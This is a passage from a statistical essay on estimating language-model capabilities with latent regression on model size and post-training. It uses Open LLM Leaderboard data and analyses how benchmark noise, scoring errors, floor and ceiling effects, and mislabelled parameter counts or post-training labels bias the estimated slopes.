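# Regressing the latent capabilities of language models on model size and post-training under benchmark noise

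## The question and the data

Latent regression is a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates a quantity that can't be observed directly, such as a pupil's ability in mathematics, and in the same step estimates how that quantity depends on observable factors. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the hidden quantity is a model's capability, and the observable factors are mainly its size and what its developers did to it after the first long round of training.

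Forecasters want to know how much model size and post-training each contribute to a language model's capabilities. If capability comes mostly from size, they can forecast it from the growth of hardware and budgets. But if a large part comes from post-training, a model can improve considerably without growing, and a forecast based on size will miss that improvement.

### Size, pretraining and post-training

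A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word in a text. Training adjusts numbers inside the network called parameters, and the parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. The largest models have billions and possibly trillions of parameters (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*).

In pretraining, the first stage, a training program feeds the network a huge amount of text, much of it from the Internet. After each prediction, the program slightly adjusts the network's parameters to make the word that actually came next more probable. The resulting model can continue any text, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

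Post-training is all the training after pretraining. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of tasks paired with good answers. Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and its predictions serve as a reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preferred and rejected answers without that second model. A newer method applies reinforcement learning to problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Willison (2025), in *2025*, dates its arrival to OpenAI's o1 models of September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek then showed with its R1 model in January 2025 that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning-like behaviour, which Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, calls a very big deal. Post-training can be cheap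 enough that anyone with a good graphics card can download a small pretrained model and tune it, and thousands of people have done so.

The interest in size goes back to scaling laws. As Kearns summarises them, a language model gets steadily better at predicting unseen text as its parameters, training text and computation grow together in the right ratios. The relation is a power law, so multiplying the parameters by ten, with the other two in step, reduces the prediction error by roughly the same proportion whatever the starting size. Researchers therefore put the parameter count on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase is one step. But these laws describe text prediction and do not directly give the share of chemistry questions a model will get right.

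### The regression on scores

For that one needs a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a known way of marking them. Each question or task is an item, scored right or wrong, and the share of items that a model gets right is its observed score. Ordinary regression takes many models, plots their scores against the explanatory variables, and finds the line that keeps the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. With one variable for size and one for post-training, the equation is

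$$y_i = \alpha + \beta \log_{10} N_i + \gamma D_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $y_i$ is the observed score of model $i$ and $N_i$ its parameter count in billions. The indicator $D_i$ is 1 if the developers instruction-tuned the model and 0 if they did not, and $\varepsilon_i$ collects everything the equation leaves out. The slope $\beta$ is the change in score for a tenfold increase in parameters, say from 7 to 70 billion. The coefficient $\gamma$ is the gap between tuned and untuned models of the same size; the untuned models are the reference category, the group against which the equation measures the others.

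Together, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ let us express the effect of tuning as an equivalent increase in model size. If, hypothetically, a tenfold increase in size adds $\beta = 15$ points and tuning adds $\gamma = 5$, then tuning has the same effect as making the model $10^{5/15} = 10^{1/3}$, or about 2.2, times larger. Forecasters want this kind of comparison, but its accuracy depends on both estimates.

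Those estimates have three problems, all of which appear in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models. The company Hugging Face ran the leaderboard until 2025, and most of the data in this field comes from it.

The scores are noisy and bounded. Some of the noise comes from sampling, because a benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have included. One of the leaderboard's tests, IFEval, has 531 items, and a model that gets 42 per cent of them right has a standard error of about 2 percentage points if the items are treated as a random draw. Other errors come from the marking. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the company re-scored all 3,751 models then on the leaderboard in February 2025 because its scoring of mathematics had been faulty. The old scorer had rejected some correct answers over their formatting.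 The correction raised the average mathematics score by 4.66 points and moved some models more than 200 places in the overall ranking, according to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*. Errors of this kind did not affect all models equally. When a user, SandInTheDunes, asked in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly* why an instruction-tuned model did so much worse at mathematics than its base version, the maintainers replied that such models do not follow the format of the worked examples in the prompt. An error like that directly affects the estimate of $\gamma$. Some simple algebra, which comes next, shows how each kind of noise affects a slope.

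No model can score above 100 per cent, and few will score much below the guessing rate on a multiple-choice test, but a straight line in $\log_{10} N$ extends past both limits. Kearns cites work by Owen in which an S-shaped logistic curve most accurately related scale to benchmark scores. On such a curve, the same gain in capability changes the score a lot in the middle of the range and very little near the ends. The slope $\beta$ therefore depends partly on how hard the benchmark is.

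A score also mixes several capabilities. To do well on the leaderboard's mathematics test, a model must solve the problem and also write the answer in a very particular form. The format of IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions, favours chat and instruction-tuned models, as Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* points out. The same post reports the opposite pattern on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four choices each. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 4.92 and its pretrained version 19.67, on a scale where guessing earns 0 and a perfect paper 100. That is about 29 against 40 per cent correct, a gap far too wide to be sampling noise. We can't tell from the score whether the tuning damaged the model's knowledge or only its way of answering. If such benchmarks are averaged together, $\gamma$ becomes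 a blend of gains and losses that may not describe any single benchmark.

The last difficulty is that model size is correlated with training practice. Researchers usually study scaling laws in controlled runs that vary the size and hold the recipe fixed. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) notes that in a public collection of models, size is confounded with training recipes, data mixtures and computing budgets. If the groups that can afford large models also have better data, $\beta$ includes the effect of the data. The bias can also go the other way. Hugging Face reviewed some 7,400 models on the first version of its leaderboard and saw a strong trend towards smaller models that performed better. Where the newer models are both smaller and better trained, a regression that ignores dates will underestimate the effect of size. The indicator $D_i$ controls only for the differences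 in training that a yes-or-no label can capture.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, which hosts openly released models for download, started the leaderboard in 2023 because the scores in papers and marketing releases came without code that others could run. The leaderboard tested every model on the same questions in the same order, using software from the research group EleutherAI. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists it among the community's most widely cited benchmarking resources.

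The second version, which had six benchmarks, replaced the first in June 2024. Hugging Face explained that models had reached the human baseline on several of the old benchmarks, that some benchmarks contained wrong answers, and that others had appeared in instruction-tuning data. The descriptions and answer formats below come from Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation*. The average scores and the item counts, which exclude missing values, come from Hardy and colleagues.

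| Benchmark | What it tests | Answer choices | Items | Average share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions, such as including a certain keyword | none (free text) | 531 | 41.8% |
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | 23 hard tasks in arithmetic, algorithms, language understanding and world knowledge | 2 to 19 | 5,758 | 49.1% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems from a set of high-school competition mathematics | none (exact match) | 686 | 12.4% |
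| GPQA | Graduate-level questions in fields such as biology, physics and chemistry | 4 | 1,192 | 30.1% |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries, object placement and team allocation, in texts of about 1,000 words | 2, 3 or 5 | 712 | 42.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across many academic subjects | 10 | 11,864 | 34.0% |

The benchmarks differ considerably in how well they distinguish between models. MMLU-Pro has more than half of all the items, so its sampling error is small, under half a percentage point for a typical model. On GPQA, the average model scores only five points above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and much of the difference between two ordinary models may be luck. Hugging Face rescales each benchmark's scores to account for guessing before averaging them, but rescaling adds no information about the models.

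Hardy and colleagues use the 4,287 models submitted up to 13 March 2025. Six have no usable parameter count, which leaves 4,281 for any regression on size. The collection is valuable because it includes the individual answers, nearly 88 million of them, whereas most rankings publish only totals.

Each model also comes with a row of metadata. A copy of the table that a user posted on Hugging Face has columns for the parameter count, the architecture, the numerical precision, the date of submission and the base model, if there is one. It also records whether the evaluation wrapped each question in a chat template, the formatting that chat models see in ordinary use. The parameter counts in that copy run from −1, presumably a code for a missing value, to 141 billion. For post-training the main label is the model type, and Hugging Face distinguishes five:

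- pretrained models
- continuously pretrained models, which had further pretraining on new text (this may include instruction or chat data)
- models fine-tuned on domain-specific datasets
- chat models, a single label for instruction tuning, RLHF, DPO and similar methods
- merges, which combine the parameters of existing models without further training

These labels are coarse. The chat label covers both a hobbyist's weekend of instruction tuning and a large company's months of preference training, and the table doesn't record how much data either used.

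The 4,287 models are also not independent of one another. Many are fine-tunes, merges or compressed copies of a small number of base models, and Hugging Face describes some on the earlier version of the leaderboard as the product of more than 20 successive steps of tuning and merging. Hardy and colleagues call this problem pseudo-replication. A hundred fine-tunes of one 7-billion-parameter model provide plenty of evidence about fine-tuning, but little more evidence about the effect of size than the base model alone. Ordinary regression treats them as a hundred separate pieces of evidence, so its margins of error are too narrow and the most popular model families have the most influence on the fitted line. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which Kearns reviews, started with 3,862 models on the leaderboard in March 2024 and kept 591 after removing redundant ones by clustering and judgement.

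The leaderboard closed in March 2025, at about the time of the snapshot. Its six benchmarks had been in use since June 2024, before OpenAI released its first o1 models. On 14 March, a post by burtenshaw on the company's site called the leaderboard "completed, retired", and someone replied to complain that independent developers now had nowhere to compare their models with others. According to Fourrier, whose team maintained the leaderboard, its two versions evaluated about 11,000 models, and the data remain available as an archive. Because the leaderboard closed about two months after R1's release, the archive covers at most the beginning of reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and this gap matters for any forecast based on the data.

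### Putting the capability on the left-hand side

The alternative to regressing scores is to regress what the scores are meant to measure:

$$\theta_i = \alpha + \beta \log_{10} N_i + \gamma D_i + e_i$$

The right-hand side has the same form as before, but the left-hand side is now $\theta_i$, a latent capability, which is an unobserved quantity inferred from many answers and assumed to drive them. Social scientists have long estimated such quantities, and Kearns gives the example of openness to experience, a personality trait. No single survey question measures it well, since the wording may be confusing or the respondent may be tired. Combining many questions helps because they share a signal but not their errors. For a language model, benchmark items replace the survey questions. A second equation relates $\theta_i$ to each answer, so that a more capable model is more likely to get an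 item right. Latent regression estimates both equations at once.

One could also estimate the capabilities first, without using model size, and then run the regression. Kearns argues against leaving size out because size predicts performance so strongly that the estimated "capability" tends to be little more than a proxy for parameter count.

Hardy and colleagues give each model seven latent capabilities. One is a general factor that affects the items of all six benchmarks, and the other six each represent what the items of one benchmark share beyond that general factor. Size and each kind of post-training have a separate slope for each capability, so tuning can help with instructions and hurt in science without the two effects cancelling out. The capabilities have no floor or ceiling, and the second equation accounts for the randomness in individual answers.

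Model size is also confounded with training practice, which is harder to correct for. The regression can include a term for the contributor (the account that submitted the model) as a rough proxy for everything the labels leave out. But the data are still observational, since people chose which models to build, and Hardy and colleagues warn against reading the estimates as causal.

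## How noise in benchmark scores changes a slope

Random noise in a benchmark score does not, on average, change the slope of that score on model size. It makes the slope harder to estimate and lowers the correlation between size and score. Errors that are correlated with size or tuning do bias the slope, and the leaderboard contains some errors of this kind.

### Random error

Suppose that capability rises in a straight line with size and that the score reflects capability plus some error. With $x_i = \log_{10} N_i$,

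$$\theta_i = a + b\,x_i + u_i, \qquad y_i = L\,\theta_i + e_i$$

Here $b$ is the slope we want, $u_i$ collects everything besides size that makes model $i$ more or less capable, and $e_i$ is the error in its score. The loading $L$ is the number of points by which the score rises for each unit of capability. Substituting the equation for capability into the equation for the score gives

$$y_i = La + Lb\,x_i + (L u_i + e_i)$$

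A regression of the score on size therefore estimates $Lb$. If $e_i$ is unrelated to size, the estimate is right on average, however large the errors are. The errors raise some scores and lower others among small and large models alike, so they scatter the points further from the line without tilting it on average.

The noise does reduce precision. For $n$ independent models the standard error of the slope is roughly

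$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{L^2\,\mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}{n\,\mathrm{Var}(x)}}$$

so more noise means a wider margin of error, and more models a narrower one. Medical statisticians know the problem from clinical trials with imprecise outcome measures. Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, simulated a trial of iron supplements that truly raised haemoglobin by 6.9 grams per litre. Random error in the blood tests increased the variance of the estimated effect by about 55 per cent. The average estimate stayed the same, but the trial now missed the effect 38 per cent of the time instead of about 20. The usual remedy is to divide the planned sample size by the reliability of the measure, so a reliability of 0.5 calls for twice as many patients.

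Correlations behave differently. A correlation compares the movement that size explains with the total spread of the scores, and noise adds to the spread. If $\rho$ is the reliability of the score,

$$\mathrm{corr}(x, y) = \sqrt{\rho}\;\,\mathrm{corr}(x, \theta)$$

When size is the only explanatory variable, the standardised slope (the slope with both variables measured in standard deviations) equals this correlation, so it shrinks by the same factor. R-squared, the share of the variance in scores that the regression explains, is multiplied by $\rho$. The table shows the effect when the true correlation between size and capability is 0.50.

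| Reliability | Raw slope | Standard error of raw slope | Correlation (standardised slope) | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | $Lb$ | 1.0 × | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | $Lb$ | 1.1 × | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 0.29 | $Lb$ | 2.1 × | 0.27 | 0.07 |

Hardy and colleagues estimated the two lower reliabilities, 0.85 for the general factor and 0.29 for the factor specific to GPQA. They fitted their models to small random samples of items, so scores on a full benchmark should usually be more reliable. The difference between the two estimates still shows why comparing correlations across benchmarks is risky. A benchmark may correlate weakly with size because size matters little for it, or only because its scores are noisy.

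Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{\rho}$ undoes the attenuation only if the estimate of the reliability $\rho$ is accurate. Suppose the true correlation is 0.50 and the true reliability is 0.40, but the analyst believes the reliability is 0.29. The observed correlation will be 0.32, and the corrected one will be 0.59.

### How large the noise is

The easiest noise to calculate comes from the limited number of items in a benchmark. If a model has probability $p$ of getting a randomly drawn item right, its score on $n$ items has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the average model on the leaderboard, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points on IFEval, 1.3 on GPQA and 0.4 on MMLU-Pro, which is much longer.

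The effect of this error depends on how much the models differ. If their true scores on IFEval had a standard deviation of 15 points, a standard error of 2.1 would leave a reliability of 0.98 and hardly affect any correlation. If their true scores on GPQA had a standard deviation of only 4 points, the reliability would be about 0.90, and a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.47. For a regression on thousands of models, this effect is minor. Noise matters much more when comparing two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems. At 50 per cent correct, the standard error is 4 points, and two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in a simple test.

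The binomial formula combines two kinds of noise, which Wang separates. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise comes from variation in a model's answers to the same question. At normal sampling temperatures, prediction noise tends to be larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise in comparisons between models was typically less than half that from prediction noise. Averaging over repeated answers removes prediction noise. Doing this and comparing models question by question reduces the smallest detectable difference on HumanEval from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

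Data noise needs more care in a regression, because every model on the leaderboard answered the same questions. An unusually hard set of questions lowers all the scores together, which changes the intercept but not the slope. A set with unusually many questions on which size helps a lot makes the slope steeper. If half of all possible questions have a slope of 30 points for a tenfold increase in size and the other half have a slope of 10, a benchmark of 100 random questions will have an average slope of 20, with a standard error of 1 point. Adding more models doesn't reduce that error, and an ordinary regression on total scores leaves it out of the slope's standard error.

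The same issue arises with questionnaires in medicine. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) simulated treatments that affect some symptoms more than others. The estimated average effect had little bias, but its standard error was much larger. This is a good reason to re-estimate the leaderboard slopes on many different samples of items, as Hardy and colleagues do.

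Prompt wording is another source of error. *The Wording Effect* (2026) cites earlier work in which formatting alone moved accuracy by tens of points. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered eight benchmarks in ways that should not affect the answer, such as typos, extra spaces, stray quotation marks and paraphrases. It built on the same evaluation software as the leaderboard. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63 per cent of cases. For most of the open models, about half of the variance in right and wrong answers came from differences between versions of the same question. That figure is an upper bound because each model answered each version only once, so some of the variance may be ordinary prediction noise.

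Some of this noise doesn't reach the total score, because errors in opposite directions cancel over hundreds of items. Paraphrasing barely changed the average accuracy of most of the open models in Brittlebench. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) cites studies in which paraphrases changed individual answers while overall accuracy and the rough order of models stayed stable. Formatting is a bigger problem because the same template applies to the whole benchmark, so its effects may not cancel.

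Suppose the choice of template moves a model's score with a standard deviation of 2 points. The total standard error on MMLU-Pro is then $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 2^2}$, or a little over 2 points, about five times the 0.4 points that come from the limited number of items. Adding items would barely reduce the total, because the variation from the template would remain. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Ordinary 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the correct value less and less often as the data grew, because they ignored variation from prompts and from the choice of AI judge. Intervals that included this variation kept their 95 per cent coverage.

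Training also involves random choices, so two runs that differ only in the random seed that fixes those choices produce somewhat different models. When Wang compared such pairs, significant differences appeared more often than chance would produce on the benchmark nq and less often on HellaSwag. The luck of a training run belongs in $u$ rather than $e$, because a lucky run may produce a model that really is better. In either term, luck widens the slope's margin of error but doesn't bias the slope unless it is correlated with model size.

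Finally, some answer keys are wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used a statistical model of how answers relate to ability to flag suspicious items. Of the flagged items, 81 per cent had a wrong or subjective key, against 3 per cent of the rest. Many of the errors had passed unchanged from older datasets into newer benchmarks. *BenchMarker* (2026) tested ten models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and found that removing badly written questions moved models by up to two places in the ranking, more than removing questions at random did.

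### What Proposition 2.4 corrects

Hardy and colleagues justify latent regression partly with Proposition 2.4. In its heading, they write that the method "corrects size effects confounded by measurement error". They make the same assumptions as in the equations above, but give each benchmark its own loading. They conclude that regressing scores on size gives a slope "attenuation" proportional to the loading, while regressing the capability itself on size recovers $b$.

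The algebra is correct, but the word "attenuation" is misleading. The proof uses the fact that the errors average zero at every size and does not use their variance. The slope on the score remains $Lb$ if the variance is set to zero or made a hundred times larger. $L$ also doesn't have to shrink the slope. Reporting scores in percentage points instead of fractions multiplies both $L$ and the slope by 100.

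$L$ converts units of capability into benchmark points. Suppose two benchmarks depend on the same capability, with loadings of 25 and 5 points per unit. If a tenfold increase in model size adds 0.6 units of capability, the raw slopes will be 15 and 3 points. Someone who compares them directly might conclude that size matters five times as much for the first benchmark as for the second. Latent regression gives a slope of 0.6 for both, an advantage it would have even if the scores contained no noise.

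Nab and colleagues derive the same formula for what they call systematic error. If a blood test always reads 5 per cent too high, an effect of 6.9 grams per litre becomes 7.2. The factor of 1.05 is clearly a mistake in that case, because the accurate and inaccurate tests both report grams per litre. Capability has no unit until a statistical model defines one, so it makes little sense to say that a benchmark's slope is too small. As in the trials, though, if $b$ is zero then $Lb$ is also zero, so a test of whether size matters at all remains valid.

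Noise in benchmark scores does not shrink a raw slope, so an analyst who tries to correct a raw slope of 3 points by dividing it by a reliability of 0.29 will wrongly report about 10. Noise in the scores does shrink a correlation or a standardised slope, and dividing by the square root of the reliability is appropriate for those. A raw slope shrinks in the classical way when the explanatory variable is noisy, for example when a parameter count is incorrect. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* explains this for the case of a single variable.

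On any one benchmark, the raw coefficients are $L\beta$ for size and $L\gamma$ for tuning, where $L$ is the loading. The loading cancels in their ratio, so tuning is equivalent to multiplying size by $10^{\gamma/\beta}$ whether the regression uses scores or capabilities. This holds only if $L$ is constant and the errors are unrelated to both size and tuning.

### Floors and ceilings

$L$ can't be constant if scores follow the S-shaped logistic curve mentioned earlier. In its simplest form the curve is

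$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-(\theta - d)}}$$

where $d$ is the difficulty of the benchmark. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model has a capability of 0 and a 70-billion-parameter model a capability of 1. The true slope is then 1 everywhere, and the table gives the slope on the score for three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Difficulty $d$ | Score of 7B model | Score of 70B model | Slope in points |
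|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −3 | 95 | 98 | 3 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 38 | 62 | 24 |
| Hard | 3 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

If the hard benchmark had four answer choices, guessing would raise both scores and reduce the slope further, to about 5 points. Fitting a straight line to such data puts the bend in the curve into the error term. The error is then related to model size, which violates the earlier result's assumption.

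The leaderboard's benchmarks are on different parts of the curve. The average score is 12 per cent on MATH Level 5 and 42 per cent on IFEval. If both followed the logistic curve, the same small gain in capability would add less than half as many points to an average model's MATH score as to its IFEval score. Kearns found that a logistic model fit benchmark scores better than a linear one, so the curvature matters in real data.

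Regressing on scores can also produce false findings about tuning. Suppose tuning adds exactly 0.5 units of capability to every model. On the hard benchmark in the table, this raises the 7B model's score by 3 points and the 70B model's by 6. The regression would show tuning having twice the effect on the larger model, even though both models gained the same amount of capability.

Wrong answer keys can lower the ceiling on a benchmark score. If 5 per cent of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95 per cent. According to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), the share of faulty questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and three other benchmarks was larger than the error rates reported for leading models. On benchmarks like these, differences between the best models may mostly reflect how they handle the faulty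 questions. Wrong keys also flatten the slope, by about 7 per cent if 5 per cent of keys are wrong, each question has four choices and mistakes are spread evenly over the incorrect ones.

The random error also varies in size along the curve, and in percentage points it is largest in the middle. Nab and colleagues note that unequal error variance does not bias a slope but makes the usual standard error wrong, and that a standard adjustment, the White estimator, corrects this. In units of capability, the error is instead smallest in the middle. On a test with 531 items, the standard error is about 0.09 units for a model that scores 50 per cent and about 0.20 for one that scores 95, because near the ceiling a large difference in capability changes the score little.

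### Errors that depend on tuning or size

Differential error is measurement error that depends on an explanatory variable. Suppose the scoring method adds $\delta$ points to the scores of tuned models for reasons unrelated to capability:

$$y_i = L\,\theta_i + \delta D_i + e_i$$

The coefficient on tuning in a regression of scores is now $L\gamma + \delta$. We cannot separate the two parts using the scores alone, and adding more models or items will not remove $\delta$.

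The answer format a benchmark requires can change the estimated effect of tuning even when the models' capabilities stay the same. Suppose tuned and untuned models both solve 40 per cent of the problems on a mathematics test, but the scorer accepts only answers in the form used in the worked examples. Untuned models tend to continue the pattern in the prompt, so they use the right form for 95 per cent of the problems they solve and score 38. Tuned models more often answer in their own style, so they use the right form only 60 per cent of the time and score 24. The regression then estimates that tuning lowers scores by 14 points. If the organisers accept any clear answer instead, both groups score 40 and the estimated effect is zero.

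The leaderboard's faulty mathematics scoring was an example of this. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, the maintainers explained to ChuckMcSneed that the scorer looked for a sentence beginning "Final Answer: The final answer is". This could lower scores drastically. In *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score*, invalid-access (2024) pointed out that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a large tuned model from Meta, scored only 2.72. One can argue that following the format of the examples is a skill too, but the benchmark's name suggests that it measures only mathematics.

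Even small differential errors can have large effects. In another of their simulated iron trials, Nab and colleagues made the blood test read 5 per cent too high in the treated group only. The estimated effect rose from 6.9 to 13.3 grams per litre, because the 5 per cent applied to the whole haemoglobin level, around 120, not just the improvement. If the supplement had done nothing, the trial would still have shown an effect 48 per cent of the time. *Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet* simulated dietary studies in which the misreporting depended on time, treatment or both. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true effect between 0.6 and 89.8 per cent of the time, depending on the pattern of misreporting.

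Latent regression does not automatically remove differential error. Hardy and colleagues consider an unmeasured trait such as "format adherence", which helps some models on many items at once. The errors on those items are then correlated, and diagnostic tests can detect correlations that the capabilities don't explain. But if the trait affects every item of one benchmark about equally, the benchmark-specific factor can absorb it. The statistical model will then fit well, and the trait will look like part of the capability. A latent slope for tuning on mathematics could therefore contain the same formatting error as the raw slope. Removing the formatting error requires outside information, such as a second scoring of the same answers by a better method.

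Errors can depend on size as well. In Brittlebench, the worst prompt change of each type lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores on six multiple-choice benchmarks by an average of 11.5 points, and the 70B version's by only 5.7. The gap between the two models would therefore be nearly 6 points wider on prompts with these changes than on clean ones, which would add about 6 points to the slope for a tenfold increase in size. Alibaba's Qwen models show a less regular pattern, losing 4.6 points at 4 billion parameters, 6.6 at 8 billion and 3.6 at 32 billion. These are worst cases from a few models, so they don't establish a general law, but they make it unsafe to assume that prompt noise is unrelated to size.

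The steeper slope on messy prompts is biased if capability means what a model can do when the question is well written, because the extra steepness then comes from differential error. If capability also includes coping with flaws such as a stray quotation mark, the steeper slope is correct and clean prompts understate the effect of size.

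## How errors in model size and post-training labels change a slope

Random errors in a model's recorded size, unlike random noise in its score, bias the slope by making size look less important than it is. The coefficient on post-training can then include part of the effect of size, so post-training may look useful even if it does nothing.

Suppose a leaderboard lists some 7-billion-parameter models as having 70 billion. These models score like small ones, so they lower the average score at 70 billion. Mistakes in the other direction raise the average at 7 billion, and both kinds of mistake flatten the fitted line.

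### Attenuation and leakage

Let $x_i$ be the true log size of a model and $w_i = x_i + v_i$ the recorded one. The error $v_i$ averages zero and is unrelated to the true size, the post-training label or anything else that affects capability. The true relation is

$$\theta_i = \alpha + b\,x_i + \gamma D_i + u_i$$

but we only have $w_i$ to put into the regression. Among models with the same label, the best linear guess of a model's true size lies between its recorded size and the group's average, $\mu_D$:

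$$E(x \mid w, D) = \mu_D + k\,(w - \mu_D), \qquad k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x \mid D)}{\mathrm{Var}(x \mid D) + \mathrm{Var}(v)}$$

The attenuation factor $k$ is the share of the variance in recorded sizes, within a label, that comes from real differences. I assume here that it is the same for tuned and untuned models. Putting the guess into the equation for capability gives

$$E(\theta \mid w, D) = \alpha + bk\,w + b(1-k)\,\mu_D + \gamma D$$

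The slope on recorded size is therefore $bk$ instead of $b$. The term with $\mu_D$ differs between the two groups, so the regression attributes that difference to tuning:

$$\text{estimated effect of tuning} = \gamma + b\,(1-k)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

For example, suppose $b = 1$ and tuning has no effect. Within each label, log size has a variance of 0.25 and the errors have a variance of 0.05, so $k = 0.25/0.30 = 0.83$. If tuned models are on average 0.3 larger in log size, or about twice as big, the regression gives a size slope of 0.83 and a tuning effect of $1 \times 0.17 \times 0.3 = 0.05$. The regression adjusts for only five-sixths of the size gap, and the rest looks like a benefit of tuning. If the tuned models were smaller on average, tuning would seem to do harm.

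*mecor* (Nab, van Smeden and colleagues, 2021) gives the general result for any number of other variables. An error in one predictor can change the coefficients of all the other predictors, even those measured without error. Attenuation also affects studies that use noisy capability estimates to predict success on other tasks.

More data makes the false finding more convincing. With 4,281 independent models, half of them tuned, and a residual standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the tuning coefficient would be about 0.016, which puts the spurious 0.05 three standard errors from zero. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming-pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. They simulated 120 days of data and controlled for people's ratings of the heat, which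 had a reliability of 0.40, instead of the actual temperature. Ice cream still appeared to predict deaths in 92 per cent of the simulations. Even with a reliability of 0.8, they calculate a false-positive rate of 16 per cent for 3,000 observations and correlations of 0.3, compared with 5 per cent for a valid test.

Adding control variables can make the attenuation worse, because they remove real differences in size from the comparison and leave the errors. Suppose most contributors each submit models of similar sizes, and the variance of true log size falls from 0.25 to 0.10 when we compare only models from the same contributor. With the same error variance of 0.05, $k$ drops from 0.83 to 0.67. If the slope falls after we add contributors to the regression, we can't tell from that alone whether the controls removed confounding or added attenuation.

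### Mislabelled post-training

Wrong labels have similar effects. Let $D^*$ be the recorded label, and suppose the mistakes are unrelated to capability once we know a model's true label and size. As an approximation, write the chance that a model really is tuned as

$$E(D \mid D^*, x) = p + m\,D^* + h\,x$$

The regression estimates the effect of tuning as $\gamma m$ and the slope on size as $b + \gamma h$. Here $m$ is the difference between the two labels in the share of models that are really tuned, and $h$ is how much that share rises for a tenfold increase in size among models with the same label.

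If 90 per cent of the models labelled as tuned and 20 per cent of those labelled as untuned have actually been tuned, $m$ is 0.7, and a true tuning effect of 0.50 will appear as 0.35. If hidden tuning is also more common among large models, with $h = 0.1$, the size slope will be 0.05 too high.

With more than two categories, errors can also exaggerate an effect. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* makes this point about studies of workplace exposures. Suppose pretrained models have an average capability of 0, domain-specific fine-tunes 0.2 and chat models 1.0. If a quarter of the models labelled as domain-specific are really chat models, the average for that label becomes 0.4, and the apparent benefit of domain-specific tuning doubles. Errors in the reference category matter most because they change every coefficient. If a tenth of the models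 labelled as pretrained were really chat models, the coefficient for every other category would fall by 0.1.

Such mistakes are plausible on the leaderboard. Hardy and colleagues describe its metadata as of unknown quality and its labels as noisy proxies. Even an accurate label can fail to show post-training. For example, a merge of two chat models inherits their tuning, but its type is "merge".

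### Wrong parameter counts

Small errors in parameter counts change the slope very little. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used published architectures to recalculate the parameter counts of 50 models from Chinchilla, an influential 2022 study of how to balance model size and training text. The counts from a standard formula differed from the reported counts for every model, by 7.4 per cent on average and 15.2 per cent at most. Even if the typical error were 15 per cent, its variance in log size would be about 0.005, which would reduce the slope in the example above by 2 per cent.

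Gross errors are more serious. If 5 per cent of models had the wrong recorded size, half of them ten times too large and half ten times too small, the error variance would be 0.05, as in the example, and the slope would shrink by a sixth.

The way the leaderboard collected model sizes could produce errors like these. In *"Unknown model size" when submitting model*, alvations asked why a submission had failed, and the maintainers replied that they read the size from the model's weight files in the safetensors format or, as a last resort, from its name. Earlier, in *Bug- model show incorrect # Params*, felixz had reported a wrong count, and the maintainers found that their program had misread the model's name. They fixed the program and asked for help finding the old entries that needed correcting, but later closed the discussion for inactivity. Hardy and colleagues left out six models, all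 with recorded sizes of zero or below, so a 70-billion-parameter model recorded as 7 billion would have stayed in the data.

Quantised models, which store each parameter with fewer bits, are another likely source of error. Some formats pack eight 4-bit parameters into one 32-bit number. A program that counts the stored numbers without unpacking them will report an eighth of the true size.

The effect also depends on the pattern of the errors. Schaeffer and colleagues altered the Chinchilla parameter counts in four ways and refitted the scaling law, in which the exponent on size corresponds to the slope.

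| Change to the parameter counts | Effect on a slope in log size | Change in the Chinchilla exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all by the same factor | None; only the intercept changes | Almost none |
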